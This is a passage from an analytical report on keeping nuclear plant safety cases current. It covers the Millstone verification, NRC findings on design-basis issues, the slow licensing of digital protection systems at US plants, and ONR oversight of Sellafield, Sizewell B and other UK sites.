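The independent check of Unit 2 almost certainly cost more than the $2.1 million fine. The company first reviewed the design and licensing basis of 63 important systems. A contractor, Parsons, then spent about 223,500 engineering hours verifying the results, according to *Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 2* (Travers, 1999). That is more than a century of full-time work for one engineer. Even at $10 an hour, it would have cost about $2.2 million.

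Parsons examined 11 of the 63 systems in detail and checked the critical design features of 56 systems needed in an accident. It also reviewed about 460 past changes to see how well the company's procedures for changing drawings, settings and other items had worked. NRC inspectors spent another 9,500 hours overseeing the work. A Connecticut advisory council chose some of the systems for review, which made it harder for the company to prepare only the ones it expected Parsons to examine.

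Parsons confirmed 75 departures from the design or licensing basis and 521 lesser errors, such as mistakes in drawings. None would have stopped a safety system from doing its job, and Travers took this as a sign that the company's own review had been adequate. It probably was adequate for the safety functions, but almost 600 errors remained after it. About 20 of the 75 departures, however, were in areas that the company had already identified as problematic and was still searching. Parsons also found that the company's process did not ensure that the figures in its accident analyses matched the plant and its operating procedures. The early unloading at Unit 1 had been a mismatch of this kind.

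Unit 3, where another contractor had found 22 comparable departures, restarted on 30 June 1998. Unit 2 was running again by late May 1999. Unit 1 never restarted. The company decided in 1998 to close it permanently on economic grounds, which also ended the requirement to verify its design.

### Checking the rest of the industry

To find out whether Millstone was unusual, NRC inspectors compared selected parts of each plant's FSAR with the plant itself during routine inspections from late January to late April 1996. Taylor (1996), in *Final Safety Analysis Report Inspection Results and Planned Improvements*, reported 219 discrepancies, with at least one at more than 85% of plants. About 85% of the discrepancies were minor. Eight were serious enough for the NRC to take or plan stronger enforcement action, and poor use of 50.59 was a significant cause of seven of these.

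Three months of partial checks could not find every discrepancy. One operator that searched its own FSAR extensively found several hundred minor discrepancies, more than the inspectors had recorded nationwide. Taylor also pointed out that the FSAR contains only a small part of a plant's design information. At some sites, inspectors had found much more serious errors in the underlying engineering calculations and modifications.

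A separate survey of refuelling found that nine sites, with 15 reactors, had to change either their practices or their licensing documents. Another 12 sites rewrote their procedures to include assumptions from the design basis. At many plants, the procedures did not include the waiting time before moving fuel that was assumed in the analysis, so a crew could follow every instruction and still break that assumption.

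The NRC had known about poor design records since the late 1980s but had relied largely on voluntary programmes to improve them. In 1993 it proposed asking operators to describe those programmes, but dropped the idea after all but one of the commenters called it unnecessary. It had also cut back its largest design inspections, partly because they burdened operators.

On 9 October 1996 the NRC made the request compulsory. Operators had 120 days to explain, under oath, how they controlled changes and why they believed their equipment and procedures still matched the design basis. They also had to explain how they found and corrected problems, assess how well these processes worked, and describe any programme to review or reconstruct their design information. Operators with no such programme had to justify not having one.

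The NRC estimated that each response would take 400 hours. Separate responses for all 110 reactors would have taken 44,000 hours, about a fifth of what Parsons spent on Unit 2 alone. The estimate covered gathering information and writing the reply, but not the much larger job of finding and fixing errors, so it is a poor guide to what operators spent in total. The industry also organised a review of licensing documents, which slipped from April to June 1997 and disappointed Samuel Collins, a director at the NRC. According to Thompson, the NRC budgeted $4.5 million a year for 12 special design inspections, or about $375,000 each.

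The sworn replies were weak evidence. The NRC's *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (NUREG-1275, Volume 14, 2000) examined a sample of replies covering 42 reactors. None stated that the operator had reviewed all of its safety systems. One operator declared that its plant complied with the design basis, but a 1997 inspection then found problems that led to enforcement action. Another reported that it had not finished verifying 25 of its 29 important systems.

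### What the event reports show

The study mainly examined the reports that operators must file when they discover certain faults. It counted those that involved a design-basis issue, such as a safety system that might not work as the design required. Operators filed more than 3,100 such reports between 1985 and 1997. The annual total rose from 194 in 1995 to 377 in 1996 and 563 in 1997.

In 1997, 70% of the reports cited a design error dating from the plant's original licensing, and only 14% cited a plant modification. Operators could name several causes, and they also cited deficient procedures (28%), human error (23%) and poor control of work (15%). At most 30% of the reports described problems that had arisen entirely after licensing, which does not fit the explanation that plants were drifting rapidly away from their safety documents. Old design errors could explain why reports nearly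 tripled between 1995 and 1997 only if people had begun to look harder.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Reports had jumped once before, to 254 in 1988, soon after the NRC began a new series of inspections to test whether safety systems could do their jobs. Of the 357 reports in 1997 that gave some indication of how the issue was found, 224 came from NRC inspectors, checks that followed an NRC warning or reviews of the design basis. Another 119 came from operating problems or chance discoveries during other work. Twenty plants reported no issues that year, and 13 of them had received fewer engineering inspection hours than the median plant.

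The study also found a correlation of 0.73 between reports and inspection hours over 1995–1997. That figure probably overstates the effect of inspection, because the NRC sends more inspectors to plants with known problems. The analysis also excluded plants with five or fewer issues over the three years. But the age of the errors and the timing of the increases do not depend on that correlation, and together they are strong evidence that much of the rise came from closer scrutiny.

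The totals would be unreliable even without these increases. Inspectors identified 620 issues in electrical systems alone from 1990 to 1993, and many seem never to have appeared in operators' event reports.

The 70% figure does not show that modifications were harmless. Inspectors who re-examine original design calculations will naturally find original design errors. Operators also assigned the causes themselves, and at older plants, where design records were often incomplete, they may have had trouble distinguishing original mistakes from those introduced by early modifications. Problems can also arise after a plant opens without any modification. At Millstone Unit 1, the crews had changed the timing of fuel moves but not the equipment.

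Some original errors also become apparent only as knowledge improves. The NRC issued 11 notices and bulletins between 1988 and 1997 about debris that could block emergency cooling, as engineers learned more about how insulation and other material would behave after an accident.

Few of the 563 issues from 1997 posed much danger. The NRC screened 449 of them, leaving out those about fires and earthquakes because the available methods were too uncertain. It classed 99 (22%) as potentially risk significant, though this first screening was cautious and would have included some false alarms. Only three of the 563 qualified as accident precursors, which are events with at least a one-in-a-million chance of leading to severe reactor core damage.

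Only five accident precursors of any kind occurred that year, and three of them involved design-basis issues. In *Causes and Significance of Design Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (2000), a letter commenting on a draft of the study, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards concluded that the design faults found so far contributed only limited risk. The committee wanted operators to report fewer of them. Less reporting would save effort, but somebody at the plant must still examine each fault to decide whether it is one of the few that matter.

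Operators also had a reason not to search too hard for problems. After a thorough design inspection, a plant often reported more issues and then received a lower NRC rating for its engineering. In 1996 the NRC tried to reduce this disincentive. For two years, it could waive fines for FSAR errors that operators found through voluntary searches. After that, it could increase fines for errors that its inspectors found first.

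### Design inspection since 2000

In 2000 the NRC began replacing its inspection programme with one that gives more weight to risk. Every plant receives a baseline set of inspections, including checks of its design, and the NRC adds more if the plant's performance falls below set thresholds. Inspectors estimate how much each finding could affect the risk of an accident, and the NRC concentrates on those that could affect it most. In 2023 it moved its engineering inspections to a four-year cycle, with one broad team inspection at each site and narrower ones in the other years, though inspectors still examine only a sample of each plant.

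The NRC also narrowed the reporting rule soon after the study appeared. An operator no longer has to file an event report merely because its plant is outside the design basis. This spares operators many reports about trivial errors, but later totals are not comparable with those from the 1990s, so event reports can no longer show whether mismatches between plants and their design basis have become rarer.

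## Replacing analogue controls with digital ones at US nuclear plants

US nuclear operators have put off modifying control electronics because a revised safety argument would cost too much or might be rejected, whereas Millstone's operator changed the way it refuelled a reactor without revising the safety argument. The NRC (2026) acknowledged that much of the operating fleet still relies on analogue controls when it approved a digital replacement for two reactors at Limerick in Pennsylvania. Operators say that the approval process has kept obsolete equipment in service. The NRC's main concern is that one software fault could disable every channel of a safety system at once.

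### Why software is hard to fit into the existing argument

A reactor protection system measures conditions such as pressure and temperature, and shuts the reactor down if one of them passes a safe limit. Designers build it with several separate channels in case some break down. The digital system at Oconee, a three-reactor plant in South Carolina, has four channels with separate power sources. Any two can trigger a shutdown, so the system still works after two have failed.

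This protection depends on the channels failing independently. If each independent channel has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, the chance that three or more fail together, which would disable the system, is about four in a million. If all four run the same program, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a fault in it disables them all, the chance of losing the system rises 26-fold, to about 104 in a million. Adding a fifth channel that runs the same program would barely reduce it.

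When several channels fail because of a shared fault, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Analogue channels can also share a fault, such as a bad batch of parts. But Benner and Arndt (2021), in *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure and where it goes*, explain that reviewers treated such faults as manufacturing or environmental problems and generally left them out of design reviews. A software error is in the code, and every channel receives an exact copy of that code.

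Testing cannot easily rule out such an error. An analogue circuit responds smoothly to its inputs, so engineers can test a sample of conditions and predict what happens in between, but a program may handle a thousand test conditions correctly and fail on the next. Since 1997 the NRC has therefore relied heavily on evidence that the supplier developed the software through a disciplined process. At the NRC's *Briefing on Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2009), Jack Grobe, one of the agency's engineering managers, contrasted this with the design of a reactor core, which NRC staff can check with their own calculations. Evidence about a process consists largely of plans, procedures and records, which helps explain why the applications became so long.

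The NRC also expects operators to show that the plant could cope if the software failed. Under a policy dating from 1993, it treats common-cause software failure as unlikely but possible. The operator assumes that the digital system has failed and reviews the accidents analysed in the FSAR. *Licensing and Inspection Lessons Learned from Recent DI&C Modernization* (2022), a set of NRC workshop slides, describes how to sort them. Some accidents need no new analysis because the failed system plays no part in them or because a worse accident already covers them. For others, the operator must show that different equipment or a member of staff would act in time. If the protection system would have shut the reactor down in 5 seconds and a person would take 10 minutes, the operator may have to calculate how the reactor would behave during those 10 minutes.

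Replacing a few cabinets of electronics can therefore mean re-examining much of a plant's accident analysis. Kelly and McDermid's warning about assumptions applies here, because many claims depend on the assumption that no single fault will disable all the channels.

The same assumption causes trouble under 50.59, whose test applies to malfunctions with a different result from those evaluated in the FSAR. An FSAR that considers the loss of one channel does not cover the loss of all four. An operator who cannot show that a shared software fault is sufficiently unlikely may therefore need a licence amendment, even if the new equipment would break down less often than the old.

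### Oconee

The NRC took between 13 months and more than five years to decide the four applications below that reached a decision.

| Plant | Application | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oconee, first attempt | 14 February 2005 | Operator withdrew it on 22 June 2006 | 16 months |
| Oconee, second attempt | 31 January 2008 | Approval in January 2010 | 2 years |
| Diablo Canyon | 26 October 2011 | Approval on 21 December 2016 | 5 years 2 months |
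| Waterford 3 | July 2020 | Approval in August 2021 | 13 months |
| Limerick | Between 8 September and 9 December 2022 | Approval on 2 January 2026 | Just over 3 years |

Oconee's owner, Duke Energy, approved a project in 2003 to replace protection equipment from the 1970s. It applied for a licence amendment on 14 February 2005, according to an NRC notice. The first formal questions came almost seven months later, as Duke Power's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2005) records.

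The review then ran into problems over common-cause failure. The NRC issued its evaluation of Duke's analysis of that risk on 12 May 2006 but withdrew the evaluation on 18 May. According to Duke Energy's *NRC Withdrawal of the Safety Evaluation for the Oconee's Defense-in-Depth & Diversity*, the NRC wanted to address the matter in its review of the whole application. Duke withdrew that application five weeks later. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International gives a different reason for the withdrawal. It reports that the supplier, Areva, was still designing the software and hardware, and the NRC wanted to review the final documents.

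Duke Energy met or telephoned the NRC six times between May 2006 and December 2007 to agree what a new application should contain. The second review was still long, with 142 document submissions, 16 supplements to the application, two rounds of formal questions and four audits, two of them at Areva's test site in Germany.

Ron Jones, a senior vice president at Duke, told the NRC in June 2009 that the documents came to more than 27,000 pages. That was about 55 pages for every day since the company applied. Alex Marion of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, doubted that NRC staff had read them all.

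Duke had by then spent more than $100 million on the project without knowing whether it could use the result. That sum covered more than the safety argument, and the company would presumably have spent much of it under any approval process. Jones objected mainly to the timing, because the NRC would not approve the system until it had passed its factory acceptance test, by which point Areva had built it. If Duke had known all this at the start, Jones said, "I would ask folks to work on something else instead."

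Duke and Areva caused some of the delay themselves. Nuclear Engineering International concluded that the review was slow mainly because they departed from long-established NRC guidance without giving the NRC enough information to judge the alternatives. For example, Areva proposed to check the software with a simulation tool that the NRC had never reviewed. The NRC had approved Areva's general design in 2000, but the design had since changed and the changes needed explaining. The NRC was also still writing some of its guidance during the review.

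Duke installed the system during refuelling outages scheduled for 2011 to 2013. POWER (2012) quoted an NRC spokesman calling it the first complete system of its kind at a US plant. At the NRC's *Briefing on Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2018), Bill Pitesa, a Duke executive on loan to the Nuclear Energy Institute, described the project as a "decade-long process" that had produced an excellent system. The NRC had an application before it for only about 40 months of that decade. Design, preparation of the second application and installation took up the rest, although uncertainty about what the NRC would accept probably lengthened some of that work.

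A much smaller project met similar difficulties. Wolf Creek in Kansas replaced the controls for its main steam and feedwater isolation valves with programmable chips that ran no conventional software. Its managers expected an easy review, but they submitted over 7,000 pages, including the résumés of the supplier's design team. The NRC approved the change in March 2009. Terry Garrett, the plant's vice president of engineering, compared the experience to swimming the English Channel and finding, halfway across, that turning back would be as hard as going on. Some of the pages were needed because Wolf Creek had asked for a broad review, so that it could use the same technology elsewhere in the plant under 50.59.

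### Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) applied on 26 October 2011 to replace a protection system at its Diablo Canyon plant in California (Allen 2013, *Supplement to License Amendment Request 11-07*). The old system was already digital, so the replacement would not be the plant's first use of software. PG&E planned to use two different technologies in the new system. An article in Nuclear Engineering International, written before the review, put the first phase at about $25 million, forecast completion by 2015 and reported a consensus that many other plants would then follow.

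The Diablo Canyon project was the pilot for new NRC guidance on digital licence amendments. The guidance scheduled 18 months for the evaluation, but the NRC issued the letter granting the amendments, *Diablo Canyon Power Plant, Units 1 and 2* (2016), almost 62 months after PG&E applied.

The NRC's *Licensing Modifications to Digital Safety Systems* (2017) found that reviews had benefited from a shared list of open questions and online access to the company's documents. The main method of predicting how much work a review would take had not worked well. The guidance sorted applications into three tiers, mostly according to whether the NRC had already approved the underlying equipment, but the work also depended on how complicated the system was, how much of the plant it affected and how complete the design was when the review began.

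The NRC waived its fees for PG&E's project because it was a pilot, so it billed no reviewers' hours. Accounts of the Oconee review give the number of documents and rounds of questions, but not the hours reviewers spent. The main measure of effort left is the length of a review, which is a poor measure because it includes time spent waiting for the operator or supplier.

PG&E apparently never installed the new system. In 2016 it was preparing to close the plant, according to EnergyTech's *Once Ill-Fated California Nuclear Plant Now On Track to Generate*, which would have left little time to recover the cost of new controls. The planned closure is therefore a more likely reason than the burden of the review, which was already over. But if the evaluation had taken 18 months, it would have ended in the spring of 2013, when PG&E would have had more reason to install the system. The NRC has since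 renewed the plant's licence for 20 years.

Evidence from the supplier GE Hitachi suggests that the approval process itself had slowed. Its engineer Frank Novak told the NRC in 2018 that the company had sold the same digital safety product to several US plants, some before the new guidance and some after. The later reviews took longer, although the guidance was meant to streamline them. The product's novelty cannot explain the increase, and Novak blamed closer scrutiny of how the company developed its software. However, this is a supplier's account of its own sales, and it does not show whether the longer reviews found faults that the shorter ones would have missed.

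### Changes to the approval process

By 2016 many in the industry had told the NRC that they hesitated to attempt digital changes, either through licence amendments or under 50.59. The NRC responded with a plan to revise its guidance on both.

The first result, in May 2018, was a supplement to its existing guidance on digital upgrades. The supplement covers less critical equipment, such as the controls for chillers. An operator can write a qualitative assessment of how likely a common-cause failure is, based on the design, the quality of the supplier's work and the equipment's operating history. If the operator can show that such a failure is sufficiently unlikely, it may be able to make the change under 50.59 without prior approval. Benner and Arndt report that operators have used the supplement widely. The supplement does not extend this option to a complete reactor protection system.

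In November 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute issued guidance on answering the 50.59 questions for digital changes. The NRC endorsed the guidance in July 2020 and, in the same year, revised its instructions to reviewers so that the depth of a review for common-cause failure depends on how much the system matters to safety.

For major systems, the most important change was a shorter licence amendment route, which the NRC introduced in December 2018. The operator makes one submission instead of two, and the NRC decides before the supplier has finished building and testing the system. Reviewers assess the design, the development process and the operator's plan for supervising the supplier. Inspectors check the rest later. The earlier decision addresses Duke's complaint about spending $100 million before it had an answer.

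As recently as April 2017, the NRC said it was reluctant to approve a system before testing because tests often led to significant design changes, which could invalidate the conclusions of a safety evaluation. The NRC also could not make an evaluation conditional on later results. Under the shorter route, it must still review the design again if it changes significantly after approval. The operator takes less financial risk, but the approved safety argument rests more on predictions about an untested system.

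The route was quick for Waterford 3 in Louisiana. Its owner applied in July 2020 to replace the computers that calculate how close the reactor core is to its limits, and received approval 13 months later. The project was narrower than Oconee's, and the old computers were already digital.

The NRC had expected the route to be used for like-for-like replacements, with all the information in one submission and no follow-up questions. Other operators instead proposed to redesign control rooms and to drop some routine tests because the new equipment could check itself. Some supplied information late or started building during the review. The NRC warned that such applications might need longer reviews and further documents.

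In 2023 the NRC widened its policy on common-cause failure. Operators may now use estimates of risk to decide how much protection against a software failure is warranted, and may propose measures other than a backup built on different technology. The industry had asked for something similar in 2009, when NRC staff and the agency's independent advisers thought nobody could estimate the risk from software well enough. Benner and Arndt still described such estimates as "quite challenging" in 2021, so the flexibility may be hard to use.

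In February 2025, the regulations still required many designs to meet a 1991 engineering standard, but the NRC told a public meeting that it was amending them to adopt a newer edition. *Summary of February 19, 2025, Information Public Meeting* (González, 2025) records that the Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to remove the requirement altogether and rely on the NRC's general design criteria. NRC staff replied that this would leave gaps for digital systems. The shorter amendment route was still interim guidance, which the NRC planned to make permanent at its next revision. The NRC's 2026 proposal on reactor licensing would also give operators more latitude under 50.59 itself.

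### Limerick

Limerick is the largest test of the shorter route so far. Its owner, now called Constellation, is replacing the analogue systems that shut down the reactors, close off their steam supply and start emergency cooling. A single digital system will do all three jobs at each reactor.

Combining these jobs makes a shared software fault more serious. Constellation's design therefore includes a second system on a different digital platform that can carry out some of the same safety functions, so that a fault in one program should not disable the other. Schumacher (2024), in *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project*, describes the two systems as diverse, with overlapping capability.

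Constellation began meeting with the NRC in 2020 and filed a separate request about common-cause failure in February 2022. It submitted the main application after a final meeting on 8 September 2022, and the NRC accepted it for review on 9 December. The amendments are dated 2 January 2026, and the NRC announced them on 5 January. The review took longer than Oconee's second review but covered more of the plant, including a redesigned control room and rewritten operating limits.

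The NRC corrected the approved amendments in February. By July, Constellation was seeking another amendment, on how long equipment may stay out of service (*License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply RICT Applications*, 2026).

Constellation (2026) puts the cost of the project at $167 million and plans to install the equipment in phases during refuelling outages. The US Department of Energy agreed in October 2021 to contribute $50 million, according to Nuclear News' *NRC OKs I&C upgrade for Limerick* (2026). If all of that goes towards the $167 million, taxpayers will cover about 30% of the cost.

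Schumacher, an engineer on the project, gave illustrative figures of $70 million to $120 million in capital cost, more than $4 million a year in direct savings and a payback period of 12 to 15 years. At $4 million a year, even the lowest capital cost would take more than 17 years to recover, so the payback period must also count other benefits, such as avoiding the rising price of obsolete parts. Limerick's older reactor is licensed until 2044, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*, which leaves 18 years from approval, minus installation time, to recover the cost. With margins this narrow, a few years of extra review could make a similar project unprofitable at a plant closer to the end of its licence.

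### How much the process delayed

Several people with direct experience said the approval process had discouraged replacements. In 2009, Jones was unsure whether Duke would start a similar project at its other plants. Pitesa told the NRC in 2018 that demand for large digital systems had been "suppressed for the last five years or so". Idaho National Laboratory's *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024) concluded that regulatory barriers had historically "largely precluded" modernising the most important safety controls, though it considered them mostly resolved.

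Operators' choices about what to replace fit this account. About three decades after digital controls reached the US market, Nuclear Engineering International reported that only around 20% of plants had converted, almost all of them in equipment without a safety role. Oconee replaced its main reactor controls, turbine controls and several other non-safety systems with digital ones between 1998 and 2008, before it had approval for the digital protection system.

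But the two kinds of equipment differed in more than regulation. A better turbine control system can prevent lost output, whereas a protection system may bring in no extra revenue. Safety systems also need more careful engineering under any regulator. Pitesa expected more operators to invest after renewing their licences, because some earlier projects had looked financially difficult. The approval process probably delayed many replacements, but nobody has counted how many would have gone ahead without it.

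Regulators in other countries have approved such systems. By 2010, fully digital protection systems were running in France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland and the UK. But regulators sometimes required an expensive hardwired backup, as they did at Sizewell B in the UK and Olkiluoto 3 in Finland.

Delaying replacement also carried safety risks. Garrett said that Wolf Creek's old controls were becoming less reliable, and Jones said that Oconee's new system would warn its operators before a component failed. In the 1990s, weak points in Oconee's analogue control systems caused unplanned shutdowns. These are good reasons to replace old equipment, but they concern ordinary breakdowns, which a protection system's separate channels are designed to withstand.

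### How real the software risk is

Common-cause software faults have occurred in US nuclear plants. During a test at Turkey Point in Florida in 1994, engineers found one in the digital sequencers, which start emergency equipment in the right order after an accident. Although the sequencers had passed their earlier tests, a self-test feature could stop any of them from responding to a real emergency signal. No accident occurred, but because all the sequencers had the defect, having separate ones gave less protection than the safety argument assumed.

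The industry and the NRC disagree about how much such cases should count. The industry compiled a list of around 300 digital failures and told the NRC in 2009 that it could not find support in them for some of the regulator's concerns. NRC staff did not accept the argument, and Marion conceded that the list was "not a robust database". NRC researchers had also studied operating experience to learn how digital systems fail, and said the results had not been particularly good.

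Pitesa argued in 2018 that the NRC was demanding near certainty, out of fear of a "ghost in the machine", when the law requires only reasonable assurance. His figures showed that plants had fewer disturbances after installing digital controls. But most of those controls had no safety role, and the figures mainly measure frequent faults. A digital system could break down less often than an analogue one and still be more likely to lose all its channels at once.

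A record with no failures would also need to be very long to settle the question. Suppose 30 digital protection systems each ran for ten years without a common-cause failure. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as one failure per system every 100 years. Many such faults would stay hidden until an emergency required the system to act, and emergencies are rare.

The NRC was therefore right not to treat good performance in ordinary operation as proof. The extra documents it demanded were also limited evidence, because even a perfect record of how a team wrote its software cannot show that the software has no faults. A backup on different technology, like the one at Limerick, makes the safety argument less dependent on either kind of evidence, but operators must buy, test and maintain a second system, which adds to the cost that had made them hesitate.

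## Safety case currency at UK nuclear sites

UK operators write their own procedures for controlling plant changes, whereas US operators apply the tests in 50.59 to decide whether a change needs approval. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses the sites, inspects how well the UK procedures work. The licence also requires operators to review their safety cases periodically. ONR has found weaknesses in how large sites control changes and carry out these reviews, and its inspectors also noted difficulties staffing safety case work at Sellafield. In 2025 a government taskforce complained that the safety cases had grown too large.

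### Four licence conditions and one modification

Every UK nuclear site licence carries the same 36 conditions. Most of them require the operator to have adequate arrangements for something and leave the details to the operator. Four do most to keep a safety case current:

- Condition 14 covers the production and assessment of safety cases, from design through to decommissioning.
- Condition 15 requires periodic and systematic review of those cases.
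- Condition 22 covers modifications to existing plant, which the operator must classify by their significance for safety.
- Condition 23 requires the safety case for an operation to identify the limits within which it is safe. These limits become operating rules.

Suppose the river-water pump from the earlier example cools a pond of used nuclear fuel. The safety case, produced under condition 14, relies on water that never exceeds 28 °C and on a pump seal that can withstand 35 °C. The manufacturer stops making the seal, and the best replacement can withstand only 30 °C.

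Under condition 22, an engineer writes a modification proposal and classifies it by how much harm could follow if the change were a mistake. A failed seal could stop the cooling, so she puts the proposal in a high class. Independent engineers then check it, and the site's nuclear safety committee, which advises the operator, considers it. ONR may also set a hold point, a stage that the operator cannot pass without ONR's permission.

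The margin has shrunk from seven degrees to two, so the revised safety case needs a new limit. Operators must switch to a backup cooling system if the water at the pump reaches 29 °C, and condition 23 makes this an operating rule. A review under condition 15, due within about ten years rather than the five allowed offshore, should examine the seal, the river and every other change to the pond together.

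Classification is the weak point because the engineer chooses the class before anyone has checked her analysis, and the class determines how thorough the checking will be. If she classes the new seal as an ordinary spare part, nobody else may notice the five-degree shortfall. Kelly and McDermid's warning about wrong "no impact" decisions also applies here.

### How Sellafield classifies modifications

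Sellafield, in north-west England, stores most of the UK's most hazardous nuclear waste, some of it in ponds and silos that are past their design life. Its operator, Sellafield Ltd, modifies these buildings to empty them. In May 2023 ONR inspected how the company classified its modifications.

*Sellafield Site*, ONR's summary of the inspection, reports six findings. One was about whether the company put effort into classification in proportion to the hazard, and another was about which proposals went to the nuclear safety committee. The other four covered more detailed matters, including modifications that affect nuclear safety only indirectly.

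One detailed finding was about the use of "mitigated consequences", the harm an accident would cause if the plant's protection worked. The summary does not describe what Sellafield had done, but the pump illustrates the risk. An engineer who assumes that the backup cooling will start may conclude that a failed seal would do little harm and put the change in a low class. Reviewers might then never ask whether the backup pump has the same seal.

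ONR grouped the six findings into three Level 4 issues, the least serious of its four levels, and gave the inspection a green rating, which means no formal action. But it said that Sellafield would have to resolve two of the three before ONR could give more weight to the company's classifications when deciding where to set hold points. A dependable classification system may therefore benefit an operator by giving ONR less reason to check individual changes itself.

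Applicants and the regulator can disagree about how much a modification matters. In 2024/25, ONR disputed the classification of three modifications to packages for transporting radioactive material, according to its *Chief Nuclear Inspector’s annual report on Great Britain’s nuclear industry* (2025). The applicants either resubmitted their proposals or faced further assessment. Three cases are little evidence of how common misclassification is, particularly at fixed plants.

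### Sellafield's improvement plan

In November 2021, ONR inspected Sellafield's arrangements for producing safety cases under condition 14. ONR found shortfalls, as had the company's own checks, and Sellafield drew up a plan to correct them over several years.

ONR also rated the site "enhanced" on the indicator "Nuclear safety case adequacy and currency". Under ONR's *Framework for the assignment of regulatory attention levels*, revised in August 2026, inspectors rate each site as needing routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced attention. For nuclear safety, they consider 17 indicators, including this one, and then make an overall judgement.

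The indicator covers both whether a safety case is good enough and whether it is up to date. An enhanced rating could therefore mean that the argument is weak, even if the plant has not changed, or that the plant has changed since a sound argument was written. A routine rating does not necessarily mean that a safety case is adequate and current, because ONR inspects only a sample of each operator's work and the framework allows inspectors to give a routine rating where they have collected no evidence.

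Inspectors returned in March 2024 to check the plan's progress. ONR's summary of the visit, *Sellafield*, gives a judgement on each part.

| Part of the plan | ONR's judgement in March 2024 |
|---|---|
| Processes for producing safety cases | Required improvements complete |
| Guidance for people who write safety cases | Adequate progress, with several years of work left |
| Assurance, or checking that the arrangements work | Required improvements complete |
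| Capability, or having enough skilled staff | Adequate progress, with some difficulties remaining |
| Safety case for the site as a whole | Work not started, which ONR accepted |

The guidance was the worst of the parts that Sellafield had begun to improve. The company had found that many of the documents were old and unreviewed. Inspectors were also unsure how, or whether, people used the guidance when writing safety cases.

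The improvements caused part of the problem. Sellafield had almost finished rewriting its processes, and ONR observed that the new processes were largely no longer connected to the old guidance. A writer could read what the process required but find no matching advice on how to do it. Kelly and McDermid's advice to check what else a repair affects would have been useful here too.

Sellafield had started writing overview documents to fill the gap, but they did not follow a common standard, and inspectors doubted that more of them would help. ONR raised a Level 4 issue, asking for a new structure for the guidance, a strategy for moving to it and a plan that took account of available staff. It will close the issue once it has these and a few sample documents. By then Sellafield will have a credible plan, but most of the guidance may still be out of date.

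ONR nevertheless rated the inspection green. It called the deficiency relatively minor because Sellafield had identified most of it and had already delivered much of the wider plan. Like the NRC's offer to waive some fines after Millstone, this approach encourages companies to look for their own errors. But it also means the rating reflects ONR's confidence in the company as much as the state of its documents.

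The inspectors set out to examine how Sellafield produces safety cases, not to compare finished cases with the buildings they describe. An experienced engineer can write an accurate safety case without reading any guidance. The findings give reason to suspect that some of Sellafield's safety cases are out of date, but they do not show how many.

Sellafield also told the inspectors that it had difficulty staffing several specialist areas, especially radiological safety, and ONR had a more serious Level 3 issue open on shortages of capability across the company. The inspectors suggested using outside contractors so that urgent work would not keep displacing work on the guidance, and making more use of contractors within the company's own safety case teams. The summary gives no staff numbers, hours or costs for the shortage.

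The public cannot easily tell whether Sellafield's safety cases still concern the regulator. ONR's 2025 report lists overall attention levels at 31 March 2025 but no ratings for individual indicators. It puts the oldest ponds and silos, the stores of special nuclear material and the site's analytical laboratories under significantly enhanced attention for safety, and the rest of the site under enhanced attention. It attributes the highest level mainly to the hazard of the waste and the age of the buildings. ONR's next annual report, published on 8 October 2026, highlighted industrial safety shortfalls at Sellafield, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026).

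### Periodic reviews at other sites

EDF runs Sizewell B, the UK's only pressurised water reactor. Its latest periodic safety review of the plant did not satisfy the regulator, ONR. ONR judged that EDF's systematic review of hazards and deterministic safety cases, which argue that the plant can withstand a set list of faults however unlikely each may be, was inadequate. It also said that EDF needed to resolve the shortfalls from the review more quickly.

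A periodic review makes a plant safer only if the operator acts on its findings. A review may find that a pump's seal no longer has enough margin, for example, but the plant is no safer until someone replaces the seal or restricts the pump's use. If the operator works slowly, some findings may still be open when the next review begins. The October 2026 report again listed periodic review at Sizewell B as needing improvement.

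ONR did not think the shortfalls serious enough to stop the reactor, and it kept Sizewell B under routine attention for nuclear safety. EDF hopes to run the plant until 2055, 20 years beyond its original design life. As the plant ages, its safety depends more on reviews of the kind that ONR found inadequate. ONR found nothing that would rule out the extension, though it identified possible gaps in EDF's assessment of the risks.

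In 2024/25 the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes and maintains the UK's nuclear warheads, was still developing the periodic review for the old building at Burghfield in Berkshire where staff assemble and dismantle warheads. A replacement on the same site was nearing the end of construction. ONR supported AWE's work on the review so that the company could justify continuing to use the existing building, which it described as strategically significant.

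ONR reports that it had closed a long-standing issue, at the second-highest level, about AWE's capability and capacity. It does not say that the Burghfield review was late, or blame a lack of staff. An operator in AWE's position needs a safety case for each building, and its managers may be reluctant to assign scarce specialists to a building that will soon close, even though that building's safety case matters until work there ends.

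ONR moved EDF's Hartlepool power station, in north-east England, to enhanced attention partly because of concerns about the production of adequate nuclear safety cases, workers' safety and the number of incidents. It raised the station to significantly enhanced attention on 24 March 2026 (Pashby, 2026, *Thirty six incidents reported at Hartlepool nuclear power plant since 2025*). This second step is weaker evidence of a safety case problem, because ONR attributed the station's growing number of events mainly to site health and safety and continued to judge the reactors safe to operate.

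An unresolved technical question also kept the safety case open at Hartlepool and its sister station, Heysham 1. Their boilers need water from sufficiently varied sources in case the normal supply fails, and ONR considered the risk elevated at both stations. The public water supply could serve as an alternative. EDF was exploring other options and preparing an updated safety case. In December 2024, it had extended both stations' planned lives by a year, to March 2027.

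When ONR reviewed EDF's plans to keep its older reactors running, it told the company that safe operation would need enough qualified staff and significant investment in safety cases. It also noted the changing age profile of EDF's workforce. In December 2024 ONR approved the transfer of a pool of technical staff from EDF to a company owned jointly by the operators of Hinkley Point C, Sizewell C and EDF's existing stations. Sharing specialists should reduce the risk that one operator has none, but it does not increase their number, and two of the three owners are building new reactors that also need them.

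### What the reviews and inspections find

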